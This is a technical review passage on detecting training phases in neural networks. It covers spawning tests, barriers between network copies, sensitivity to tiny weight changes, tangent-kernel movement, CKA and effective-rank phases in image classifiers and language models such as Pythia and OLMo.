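The weight-space test described earlier, which splits a network into two copies and compares them after training, is now often called spawning. In the original version, from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019; conference paper 2020), each copy gets its own random data order and random changes to the images, such as crops. After training, Frankle and colleagues mixed the two sets of final weights in 30 proportions, from all of one to all of the other. The barrier is the highest classification error of any mixture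 minus the average error of the two copies, although later studies often use the loss instead. If the copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has an error of 30%, the barrier is 21.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 points. The two copies then lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, and can be averaged without harm.

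Of the five standard image classifiers they tested, only the smallest was stable at initialisation. In the other four, the error rose to the level of random guessing between copies that had split at the start. All four became stable later:

| Network | Stable from | Share of training | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
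| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Later splits leave the copies less time to separate, which could have produced this pattern by itself. Frankle and colleagues tested this by restarting the learning-rate schedule at every split and training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, and the barriers hardly changed.

When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones. Copies that split at that point ended up separated by more than half the distance a network travels in all of training, yet every mixture of them worked as well as the copies themselves. So two networks can be far apart in weight space with no barrier between them. Sensitivity may still be linked to speed, because the networks covered the remaining distance over about 60,000 steps and may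 have moved much faster in the first 2,000.

### The cost, and why the answer comes late

Training the copies accounts for nearly all the compute. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so running 30 mixtures on the test images takes 300,000 forward passes, about as much compute as two of the roughly 160 epochs in a training run. Ten splits take 11 complete runs, and averaging over several starting networks and data orders, as Frankle and colleagues did, multiplies that number.

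The result is available only after training because the definition compares finished networks. Frankle and colleagues checked whether the barrier appears sooner by also measuring it after every epoch for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Copies that were stable at the end had generally been stable at every epoch, while copies split at initialisation developed a barrier quickly, so one could often stop the test early.

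Stopping early causes two problems. Barriers are necessarily small at first, because an untrained network performs little better than random guessing. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error of 90%, so copies with an error of 70% would normally show a barrier of at most 20 points. An early barrier can also disappear. When Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from VGG-16 and split it at step 1,000, the barrier rose sharply and then shrank to zero by the end of training.

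They also tried simpler comparisons of the finished copies, including the distance between their weights and the number of test images they classified differently. Both measures fell along with the barrier in heavily pruned networks, but neither changed noticeably when the barrier vanished in complete networks. Measures that take less compute may therefore not be reliable replacements for the barrier.

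### One changed weight

The copies in a spawning test receive different data at every step after the split, so the test cannot separate the network's own sensitivity from the continuing effect of the noise. Kwok and colleagues avoid this by giving the copies identical data, and they confirmed that two undisturbed copies finish with exactly the same weights. They report the size of each disturbance relative to the network's initial weights.

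Kwok and colleagues used two types of disturbance. One was an extra gradient step on an independent batch, rescaled to the chosen size, so it pointed in a direction that training might take anyway. The other was random noise in all directions. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01% at initialisation reliably produced a large barrier at the end of training. They then applied disturbances of this strength to ever smaller fractions of the weights. Changing a single weight was still enough, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

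Sensitivity fell steeply during the first 0.5% of training, which was only 125 of the 25,000 steps. It kept falling, and by the halfway point only a disturbance of 10% still produced a barrier.

The steep fall in sensitivity came during the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted until step 500, so the learning rate was still rising at step 125. All else being equal, a rising learning rate lowers s, so a similarity detector could report increasing chaos while sensitivity fell. This is a prediction, because Kwok and colleagues did not measure consecutive similarity, but it would be easy to test.

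A barrier might mean only that the copies had the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues checked this by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The reordering did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

Longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network both reduced sensitivity, but even together they did not remove the barriers at initialisation. The effect of batch size is unclear, because larger batches improve stability according to the main text but raise the barriers according to an appendix.

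### Does the distance grow exponentially?

A positive Lyapunov exponent implies that the distance between the weights grows exponentially, at least until it levels off. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found none in either this distance or the barrier. The curves for small and large disturbances were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under a simple linear rule, a disturbance that started ten times as large would stay ten times as large. The distance may have grown very quickly and levelled off before the curves could show the growth.

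In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) did find clear exponential growth in the distance between disturbed and undisturbed networks, at unusually large learning rates. Their main example was a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. They changed every starting weight by at most 0.00000001 and set the learning rate to 10. The distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. Averaged over 50 random starting points, the exponent was about 0.68 per step, so the distance nearly doubled at each step.

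At small learning rates, no starting point showed exponential growth. Exponential growth began at rates between 1 and 10, and the network reached 90% test accuracy fastest at about 7.5, where nearly every starting point was chaotic. The pattern also held for deeper networks, a convolutional network and other datasets. Chaos in the strict sense can therefore occur in training and is not necessarily a sign of trouble. However, Jiménez-González and colleagues did not test small batches or learning-rate schedules, which are used in ordinary training and were included in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

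### Separate weights in a shared basin

The distance between two copies and the barrier between them measure different things, as some of Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning results show. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After a disturbance of 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning, the copies finished about 39 units apart, and a disturbance a thousand times larger only increased this to about 40. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases. The weights were sensitive enough that even the tiny disturbance sent them along a different path, but the copies still reached the same basin, and so the same kind of solution.

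In language models, more pre-training did not always reduce sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of Google's BERT on several standard tasks, and on two of them the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, with 1 billion weights, on school mathematics problems also showed that longer pre-training can increase sensitivity. A detector therefore cannot rely on a network moving from chaotic to stable once and staying there.

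In networks trained from scratch on images, copies that were further apart had higher barriers between them. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two copies had little or no relation to the barrier.

### What CKA says about two copies

Kwok and colleagues also compared the copies' representations after training, using angular CKA on 1,000 inputs and an estimator that reduces the bias from small samples. In ResNet-20, earlier and larger disturbances led to larger angles, and larger angles correlated with higher barriers. This gives some support for using representation similarity to measure sensitivity. But they compared two copies at the same step, whereas a phase detector compares one network with its own earlier states.

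The relation is also imperfect. Pairs with no barrier still had angles above zero, probably because networks in the same basin can give different answers on individual inputs. Networks with similar representations can be in different basins, because networks can compute the same thing with different weights.

A network with two hidden neurons shows why. The first neuron passes on the input x₁ and the second passes on x₂, both positive, and the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged for every input, and CKA between the original and swapped hidden layers is 1. But halfway between the two sets of weights, both neurons compute the average of x₁ and x₂, and both output weights are zero, so the network returns 0 for every input. There is therefore a barrier between two networks that behave identically.

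### The best evidence for using movement

Zhou and colleagues measured movement and sensitivity in the same networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. To measure sensitivity, they took two identical copies of a network, disturbed the weights of one by 0.0000001 at one training step, trained both on identical data and compared them at a later step. They varied both the step at which they disturbed the weights and the step at which they compared the copies.

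In VGG-16, sensitivity dropped at about step 2,500, when the weights changed direction. Zhou and colleagues call this change an inflection point and the early sensitivity the chaos effect. A disturbance before the inflection point produced a substantial barrier between the copies only if they were compared after it. The share of test images on which the copies disagreed followed a similar pattern.

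To measure movement, they used the tangent kernel, the matrix described earlier that records how a small training step on one input would shift the output on another. Its entry for inputs i and j is

H(i, j) = g(i) · g(j),

where g(i) is the gradient of the network's output for input i with respect to all the weights. They joined the entries into one long vector per checkpoint and took 1 minus the cosine between checkpoints. This is the same calculation as for consecutive similarity, applied to a different object.

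The distance between adjacent checkpoints started large and quickly dropped to a low level. The drop coincided with the inflection point in VGG-16 and in ResNet-20, where both came between steps 100 and 500. During the later drift inside a narrow cone, which Zhou and colleagues call the cone effect, the kernel's distance from any later reference checkpoint rose and then levelled off.

This is the best support for using movement as a stand-in for sensitivity, since comparing adjacent checkpoints marked the end of the sensitive period without a second copy. A falling learning rate cannot explain the transition, because the rate in these runs stayed at 0.1 until epoch 80, long afterward. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) had already reported a similar pattern in a run with a constant learning rate. The barrier between spawned copies dropped within a few epochs, and the kernel changed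 very fast at first, then slowly and steadily.

Both studies used only image classifiers, and they show agreement at only one phase boundary, near the start of training. Many quantities change fast at the start and slowly later, so any of them could seem to track sensitivity. A range of 100 to 500 steps is also too wide to show that the two changes coincide exactly.

The kernel also contains more than the representations do. For a network with a single output, w · φ(x), the gradient with respect to the readout weights w is the representation φ(x). The readout's share of H(i, j) is therefore φ(i) · φ(j), the dot product of the two inputs' representations. Each earlier layer adds its own term. These terms can change the kernel while the final representations stay the same, and a detector based on the final layer would miss that change.

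Computing the kernel requires a gradient for every probe input, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. For 100 probes and GPT-2, that is 12.4 billion numbers, or about 50 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Processing the gradients in parts avoids storing them all at once, but the method is still more complicated than one that uses only forward passes.

### Sensitivity in language-model training

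Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tested a small language model with 77 million weights during a 5,000-step training run. They copied ten checkpoints, disturbed the weights of one copy of each by 0.001% and trained both copies on the same batches. After 200 steps they compared the copies' next updates, dividing the distance between the two updates by the length of the undisturbed copy's update. A value near 0 means the copies are still taking nearly the same steps.

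The value was 0.960 for the checkpoint at step 2,000 and 0.039 for the one at step 4,000. After 1,000 more steps, the copies from step 2,000 predicted different most likely next tokens at 27% of positions, compared with 1–1.5% for the copies from step 4,000. Loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 in either case. The original run's loss curve was smooth and showed no sign of the difference.

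Disturbing Adam's running averages instead of the weights had about as much effect. Two checkpoints with the same weights produce the same representations on every input, but they can train differently from then on if these averages differ. Measurements based on forward passes at a single checkpoint cannot detect the difference in averages.

Liu and colleagues also built a sensitivity score, which uses second derivatives to calculate how a tiny random change in the weights would affect the next updates. They compared how well this score and simpler quantities predicted how far the copies' updates would separate. Across the ten checkpoints, the correlation was 0.64 for the score and 0.98 for both the size of the update and the learning rate. Movement, measured by update size, and the learning-rate schedule therefore both predicted sensitivity very well in this run.

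Their results from three runs with different seeds point the same way. For each run, they report the separation at the checkpoints with the highest and lowest sensitivity scores. Sorted by step, the six values are:

| Step | Seed | Separation of updates after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2 | 0.957 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.960 |
| 3,500 | 3 | 0.236 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0.022 |

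The separation depends almost entirely on the step and hardly on the seed. The obvious explanation is the learning rate, which was falling along a cosine curve throughout this part of the run. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints from different seeds at the same step. In the median pair, the checkpoint with the higher score had a separation only about 0.003 larger. Adding the score to simple predictors, including the learning rate and the update size, did not consistently improve predictions on held-out runs.

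A lower learning rate can reduce sensitivity directly. In the saddle example, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the growth over 500 steps from 145-fold to 1.6-fold. Learning-rate decay also creates false boundaries in a similarity curve, so whether a "stable" label late in the decay is correct depends on what it means. The label is false if it means that the network has stopped learning anything new, but it may be correct if it means that small disturbances no longer matter. Dividing the movement of the representations by the movement of the weights, as suggested earlier, would remove the part of the signal that reflects this second kind of stability.

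It also means that a detector has to predict sensitivity better than the learning rate does, as it has to for phase labels. Liu and colleagues also found a contrast between sensitive and insensitive checkpoints in a continuation of OLMo-2 with 1.5 billion weights, but the effects were much smaller. After 200 steps, the average disagreement on the next token was 2.3%.

### Comparing two briefly trained copies

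The results suggest a cheaper hybrid, which keeps the second copy but replaces the barrier with a comparison of representations:

1. At a checkpoint, copy the weights and the optimiser's state, and change the copied weights by about 0.001% in a random direction.
2. Train the copy for 200 steps on the same batches that the original run uses next.
3. Every 50 steps, run the probe inputs through both networks and measure the distance between their representations, divided by the length of the original's.
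4. Repeat with another random direction, and once with no change at all.

The unchanged copy should stay identical to the original. If it doesn't, rounding differences in the hardware are adding another disturbance. The original run continues during the test, so each test adds 200 steps of training, and its result is available 200 steps later. Ten tests with one disturbance each would double the compute of a 2,000-step run but add only 2% to a 100,000-step run. Ten splits trained to the end, as in the design of Kwok and colleagues, would take the compute of 5.5 complete runs at either length.

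Both copies need the same batches. Liu and colleagues found that with different data orders, the updates of the two copies were about 1.4 apart on average, compared with about 0.5 for disturbed copies on the same batches. Two unrelated directions of length 1 are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so the different data had already made the updates unrelated, and the distance could barely distinguish one checkpoint from another.

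Cosine similarity is unsuitable for the first measurements. If two fingerprints differ by 0.001% of their length, their cosine is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish from 1. The distance between the fingerprints is easier to resolve. Low-precision weights cause a similar problem. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, neighbouring values are 0.4–0.8% apart, so rounding would erase most changes of 0.001%. The disturbance should be applied to the 32-bit master copy of the weights, if there is one.

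If the distance grows from 0.00001 to 0.0001 after 50 steps and to 0.001 after 100, the exponent is ln(10)/50, or 0.046 per step. If the distance is already 0.5 after 50 steps and stays there, the disturbance was too large or the first measurement came too late to show the growth. If the distance stays near 0.00001, the network is insensitive to this disturbance over this period.

The last case calls for caution because, in VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues found no substantial barrier until the comparison passed step 2,500, even when they disturbed the weights at the very start. A 200-step test at step 500 might therefore find no barrier between copies that would later end up in different basins. Comparing predictions carries the opposite risk, since Frankle and colleagues found that copies can differ in many of their predictions and still share a basin. A sensible precaution is to train a few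 pairs to the end in one run, measure their barriers, and check whether the short test ranks the checkpoints in the same order.

McEntire's GPT-2 runs would suit a first trial. One run has 40 checkpoints, and a single 200-step test at each would take as much compute as four more runs. Comparing the 40 sensitivity measurements with s and the learning rate would be enough to see whether s provides any information about sensitivity beyond what the learning rate schedule provides.

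## What comparisons across measures and models have found

Consecutive similarity is one of many measures that researchers can track during training. Tests that compare several measures, or apply one measure to models of different sizes, give some idea of which phases consecutive similarity is likely to detect and which it is likely to miss.

### Fifty-three measures on two arithmetic tasks

The most reliable ways of finding training phases require knowing in advance how the network solves its task. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, presented at ICML 2026, compares 53 measures that don't require this knowledge and are computed from the network's weights, representations or outputs. The study fits a hidden Markov model to each measure's values over training and checks how well the resulting states recover the phases.

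The two tasks are ordinary modular addition and a multilingual version in which each language's share of the training data controls how much the transitions overlap. A network presumably learns a language later if it has less data for it, so nearly equal shares should bring the transitions close together.

Three measures were most consistently among the best:

- Prediction entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers. With ten equally likely answers it is ln 10, or 2.3. If one answer gets 99% and the other nine share the rest, it is 0.08.
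- PCA effective dimension is roughly the number of principal directions that account for most of the variation in the representations.
- The local learning coefficient is the count-like measure of weights in use that Hoogland and colleagues tracked.

Prediction entropy, effective dimension and the local learning coefficient each describe a single checkpoint, whereas consecutive similarity, s, describes the change between two. This may matter for phase detection. If a network changes equally fast in two phases, s is the same in both, but its prediction entropy or effective dimension may still differ. Those two measures also need only forward passes on a fixed set of inputs, so anyone who already records activation fingerprints can add them with very little extra compute. The local learning coefficient needs far more compute than either.

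Recovery worsened for all 53 measures once transitions overlapped. It also worsened when the study fitted the hidden Markov model to validation accuracy itself, so the labelling rule probably accounts for part of the failure.

Overlap between two transitions can hide the boundary between them. Suppose a network learns two languages, and its accuracy in each follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that takes 1,000 steps to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. If the midpoints are 3,000 steps apart, average accuracy rises, levels off halfway and rises again. If they are less than about 600 steps apart, average accuracy speeds up and slows down only once, so the curve doesn't show two separate transitions. Consecutive similarity can separate slightly closer transitions. If the two languages change the representations in unrelated directions, 1 − s has two peaks as long as the midpoints are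 at least about 440 steps apart and the gap between checkpoints is much smaller than that. Language models learn many abilities in close succession, so overlap is likely to be common.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, a measure similar to effective dimension, in a one-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97. Spectral entropy is high when many directions share the variance and low when a few directions carry most of it. It was computed on 512 fixed probe inputs every 100 steps, across five seeds. It stayed at about 0.75–0.80 for the first 200 steps, while the network memorised its training examples. It then collapsed over a phase that lasted until the network generalised, at step 14,260 on average. This phase spanned about 140 measurement intervals, so consecutive similarity might have changed very little at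 any one of them.

The 512 probe inputs came from the training set, which had only about 1,880 examples if it contained 20% of all pairs of numbers. Some of the change in entropy could therefore be specific to examples the network had memorised.

Representation similarity has also done badly in a test of compositional learning, in which a network combines skills it has already learned. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) tests recurrent networks on a combined task that requires waiting and then choosing the weaker of two stimuli. Some of the networks first practised only some of the component tasks, then learned the combined task with only their input weights trainable. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity evolves over time within a trial, captured how the representations developed across the different training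 histories, but CKA and Procrustes distance did not. The test compared groups of networks with different histories, not consecutive checkpoints of one run, so it is only indirect evidence about phase detection.

### Do larger language models settle earlier?

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used CKA to study how quickly language models of different sizes approach their final state. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, it compared checkpoints from training with the last checkpoint. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, and the paper computed CKA from these outputs, not from the total.

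After 20% of training, the largest model's average CKA with its final state was about 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 for the 70M and 160M models. Early layers converged first in models of every size, which agrees with the ITDA comparison of Pythia checkpoints. The largest model had higher averages because more of its later layers also converged early.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training. This is a loose use of "stabilise", since a CKA of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and 0.7 to 46 degrees. In a further analysis, they counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 (63 degrees) in the first 10% of training.

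That analysis linked early convergence to effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially. Attention layers whose weights had a high effective rank tended to converge early, with correlations from 0.73 in the 2.8B model to 1.00 in the 70M model. The 70M model has only six layers, so its perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with more layers. For the MLPs, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model but only 0.11 in the largest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish that a higher rank causes faster convergence.

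The learning rate could also explain part of the difference between sizes. In the published Pythia training settings, the peak rate was 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00016 for the 2.8B model. A higher rate can keep representations changing until the schedule lowers it, so the small models might have settled late because of their learning rate rather than their size.

Width is a less likely explanation. Standard CKA has a higher floor in wider models, and the 2.8B model's representations have 2,560 entries, compared with 512 for the 70M model. With 10,000 unrelated inputs, the floor would be about 0.20 for the 2.8B model and 0.05 for the 70M model. But Diehl Martinez and colleagues used the last training batch, which has about two million tokens in Pythia. If they counted every token as an input, both floors are negligible.

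### Why McEntire's larger model looked chaotic

These results seem to contradict McEntire, whose 1.5B model was chaotic at 64% of its checkpoints while the 124M model almost never was. Both could be correct, because the studies measured different things at different times.

McEntire's comparison of consecutive checkpoints measures how fast representations change, while a comparison with the last checkpoint measures how far they still have to go. A model that gets close to its final state sooner may have moved faster on the way. Suppose the representations of two models each turn 90 degrees in total, always in the same direction. The larger model turns 3 degrees per interval and finishes after 30 intervals, while the smaller one turns 1 degree per interval and needs 90. During the first 30 intervals, the larger model's consecutive checkpoints are less similar (0.9986 compared with 0.9998).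 But after those 30 intervals, its similarity to its final state is 1, while the smaller model's is only 0.5.

The studies also cover very different periods of training. McEntire's runs lasted 2,000 steps, which is 1.4% of the 143,000 steps in a Pythia run. The chaotic checkpoints of the 1.5B model add up to about 1,280 steps. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 3,000, at step 1,000, so a chaotic phase of that length would hardly have appeared in their curves. Step counts are only roughly comparable, because the amount of data per step can differ between runs.

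The choice of measure may also matter, since if a large model's representations were mostly rotating, they would look chaotic by McEntire's raw cosine but stable by CKA. The different layers and McEntire's borrowed thresholds could also contribute.

Computing both measures on the same models would help distinguish between these explanations. The public Pythia checkpoints are mostly too far apart to match McEntire's runs. However, a researcher could retrain a small and a large model for the first few thousand steps, with the same learning rate and closely spaced checkpoints, and compare the curves. For now, the two studies don't show whether larger models are generally more or less stable.

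### Phases of expansion and contraction

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for phases in how widely representations spread. They ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models and recorded the last layer's representation of each sequence's final token. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal direction i, their main measure is

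effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions have equal variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The second measure was how quickly variance falls when the directions are ranked from most to least variance.

Li and colleagues found three phases in both model families. While the learning rate was ramping up, the representations rapidly collapsed onto a few directions. They then expanded, with the effective rank growing two- to threefold, and later contracted. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. The sequence did not depend on the number of inputs, their length or the layer, and it also appeared in models with fewer than a billion weights. OLMo-2 7B may have begun another round of expansion and contraction late in training, so the number of phases could depend on the length of training.

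The phases coincided with some changes in ability. To measure how closely the Pythia models followed short phrases from their training data, Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest run of most recent words that also occurs in the data and predicts what usually follows it. Agreement rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on science questions rose in both phases.

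The three phases also appeared in a much simpler model, with one linear layer that produces features and another that classifies them. All three occurred only if some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. Both conditions hold for language models. GPT-2, for instance, has 768 features and 50,257 possible tokens, some of which are far more common than others.

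Consecutive similarity can't distinguish expansion from contraction, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the centred representations extend 1 unit along one direction and 0.5 along another. The table gives the result of lengthening or shortening the second by 0.1:

| | Cosine with the original | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.65 |
| Second direction lengthened to 0.6 | 0.997 | 1.78 |
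| Second direction shortened to 0.4 | 0.997 | 1.49 |

The boundary between the two phases may even look especially stable. If the expansion slows, stops and then reverses, the spread changes most slowly at the turning point, so s could be highest there. A detector that looks for drops in similarity would then miss the boundary. Also recording the effective rank, which can be computed from the same fingerprints, would solve this problem.

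The first boundary comes at the end of the learning-rate ramp, so the schedule may have helped produce it. The second comes while the learning rate is falling smoothly, which doesn't obviously explain a switch from expansion to contraction.

Phases in what models predict can also be consistent across models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers and two other designs, trained on two different datasets. Their behaviour changed in highly consistent ways over training, and three simple heuristics, including word frequency, explained up to 98% of the variation in their word-level predictions. Such output-based phases could provide reference labels for testing a similarity detector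 on models of different sizes. If the detector's labels varied strongly with size, as McEntire's did, differences in what the models had learned to predict would be a less likely explanation.

### Representations that settle before accuracy does

Representations can stop changing visibly while a model is still improving. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small six-layer transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. A typical question asks for the distance between two cities, which appear only as random ID numbers. The models never received the cities' coordinates, but a linear readout could recover them from the representations the models formed. Park reports that these representations were "essentially fixed" after about 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

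The learning rate is unlikely to have caused this. It fell in a straight line after 50 warm-up steps, so it was still at about 85% of its peak when the representations settled.

However, the evidence that the representations were fixed is mostly visual. Park plotted their main principal directions at six checkpoints for three of the tasks. Each representation has 256 entries, so a plot of two or three directions would not show changes in the other directions. Computing CKA or a centred cosine between the same checkpoints would be a stronger test.

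The choice of probe inputs may also explain the result. Each of Park's inputs contained a task name and one city, while every task involves at least two cities. The representations therefore reflect how the model encodes a city but not how it combines several cities into an answer. If the model later improved because it combined cities better, a similarity detector with these inputs would label it "stable" while it was still learning the task. Adding complete questions to the probe set and recording the representation just before the answer would test this explanation.

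### Features that form before the loss falls

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* that useful features can form while the loss is nearly flat. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. In six of these, the best loss models could reach fell slowly as compute increased and then dropped sharply. Individual training runs had similar drops.

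To look for earlier progress, Naidu and colleagues checked whether the representations contained the intermediate results of standard algorithms. In binary addition, one such result is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a sum is too large for one digit. They trained small classifiers called linear probes (distinct from a similarity detector's probe inputs) on 10,000 examples for each layer and token position. In several tasks, these classifiers could read some intermediate results before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call these results quiet features.

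A classifier can find information that a network doesn't use, so they also removed the features and measured the damage. If the classifier computes w · x + b from a representation x, the edited representation is

x − ((w · x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w.

This is the smallest change that leaves the classifier undecided. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 2), the classifier's score is 11 and the edited representation is (−0.32, 0.24), which has a score of 0. Naidu and colleagues compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing a random direction:

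| Task and input size | Feature removed | Extra change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | First operand | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | First operand | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | First operand | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | First operand | −0.05 |
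| Breadth-first graph search | Queue of points to visit | −43.6 |
| Largest sum in a list | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

The networks clearly relied on the carry. The results for the first operand (the next bit of the first number) are much less consistent, so not every readable feature is important.

A small feature that forms gradually could be very hard to detect from similarity between checkpoints, which Naidu and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a new feature, at right angles to the existing representation, grows evenly over ten intervals until it is 10% as long as the rest. The final representation then has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the one from before the feature appeared. Consecutive checkpoints have a similarity of at least 0.99995, because each movement is ten times smaller and the drop below 1 depends on its square. Using the older checkpoint as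 the reference therefore makes the drop about 100 times larger.

Even if a detector found the feature, scoring it against accuracy could count the detection as an error. If the feature forms at step 8,000, accuracy rises at step 10,000, and checkpoints are saved every 50 steps, the detection is 40 checkpoints early. A standard scoring rule with a small margin would record one false alarm and one missed boundary, even though the change was real and mattered later. The classifiers of Naidu and colleagues would be a better reference in such cases, but they require knowing which features to look for.

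### Signals that settle before accuracy does

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La, Ugail and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations from forward passes can signal that accuracy is about to level off. They trained nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, once each. After every epoch, they averaged the activations in each of four layers, giving one number per layer. From these four series, they computed one score for long-range patterns over time and another for how much the layers' synchrony varied, then combined the two scores into an index.

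In a DenseNet-121 classifier, the index became steady at epoch 15, about seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. But this depends on how steady it has to be. The table gives the first epoch at which the index's standard deviation over five epochs fell below each threshold:

| Network | Below 0.25 | Below 0.30 | Below 0.35 | Accuracy levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 22 |
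| ResNet-18 | never | never | 18 | 22 |
| ResNet-101 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 27 | 9 | 52 |

With the strictest threshold, the signal for DenseNet-121 comes two epochs too late. For VGG-16, changing the threshold shifts the signal by 18 epochs. The index also depends on the lowest and highest values from the whole run, so it can't be computed during training unless the method is changed.

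La and colleagues found that the long-range score separated the easier dataset, CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100 in 11 of the 16 parameter settings they tried. Run length might explain some of the separation, because all the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 25–38 epochs, all the CIFAR-100 runs lasted 55–58, and estimates of long-range patterns can depend on the length of the series. They also derived four types of training from the same nine runs, which they describe as hypotheses to test on new runs.

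Averaging a whole layer into one number discards most of the information a similarity score uses. If half the neurons become more active and the other half less active by the same amount, the average stays the same even though the representation has changed. The approach needs very little storage, but La and colleagues did not compare it with consecutive similarity, and these results give no reason to prefer it.

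### Similarity and weight change in fine-tuning

Weight change is the most obvious alternative to representation similarity, since it requires no probe inputs or forward passes. Xia (2026) compared the two directly in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can classify images into categories it was not specifically trained on, but fine-tuning it on one task usually damages this ability. Xia tested which internal signals could identify the runs with the most damage.

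The main experiment had 48 fine-tuning runs, covering two datasets (satellite images and pets), four learning rates, three seeds and two methods. One method updated the whole image encoder. The other, LoRA, trained small additions to some of the weight matrices. After each run, Xia measured what share of the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained. The signals compared the fine-tuned model with the original one, using about 200 unlabelled images where a signal needed any. The table gives their rank correlations with the share of accuracy retained, along with results from another 48 runs on textures and traffic signs:

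| Signal | First 48 runs | Further 48 runs | Further runs, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosine distance between output representations | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.94 |
| Change in the spread of attention | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

CKA had the strongest correlation at the end of training, but its lead over weight change is uncertain. Runs that differ only in their seed are not independent, so Xia resampled the 16 configurations instead of the 48 runs. The resampling distinguished CKA's correlation from that of the change in attention, but not from those of weight change or the cosine distance. After the first epoch of the further runs, weight change predicted the final result as well as CKA did.

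Xia used the standard version of CKA on only 200 images, which probably inflated the scores. This inflation matters less here than it would for a fixed threshold, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the runs.

The learning rate is again an important baseline. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method in the main experiment, retained accuracy fell steadily as the learning rate rose. When Xia updated the whole encoder on satellite images, for example, retained accuracy dropped from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. Any signal that follows the learning rate would therefore correlate fairly well with retained accuracy. CKA's correlation with retained accuracy averaged 0.79 within the combinations, compared with 0.96 across all 48 runs.

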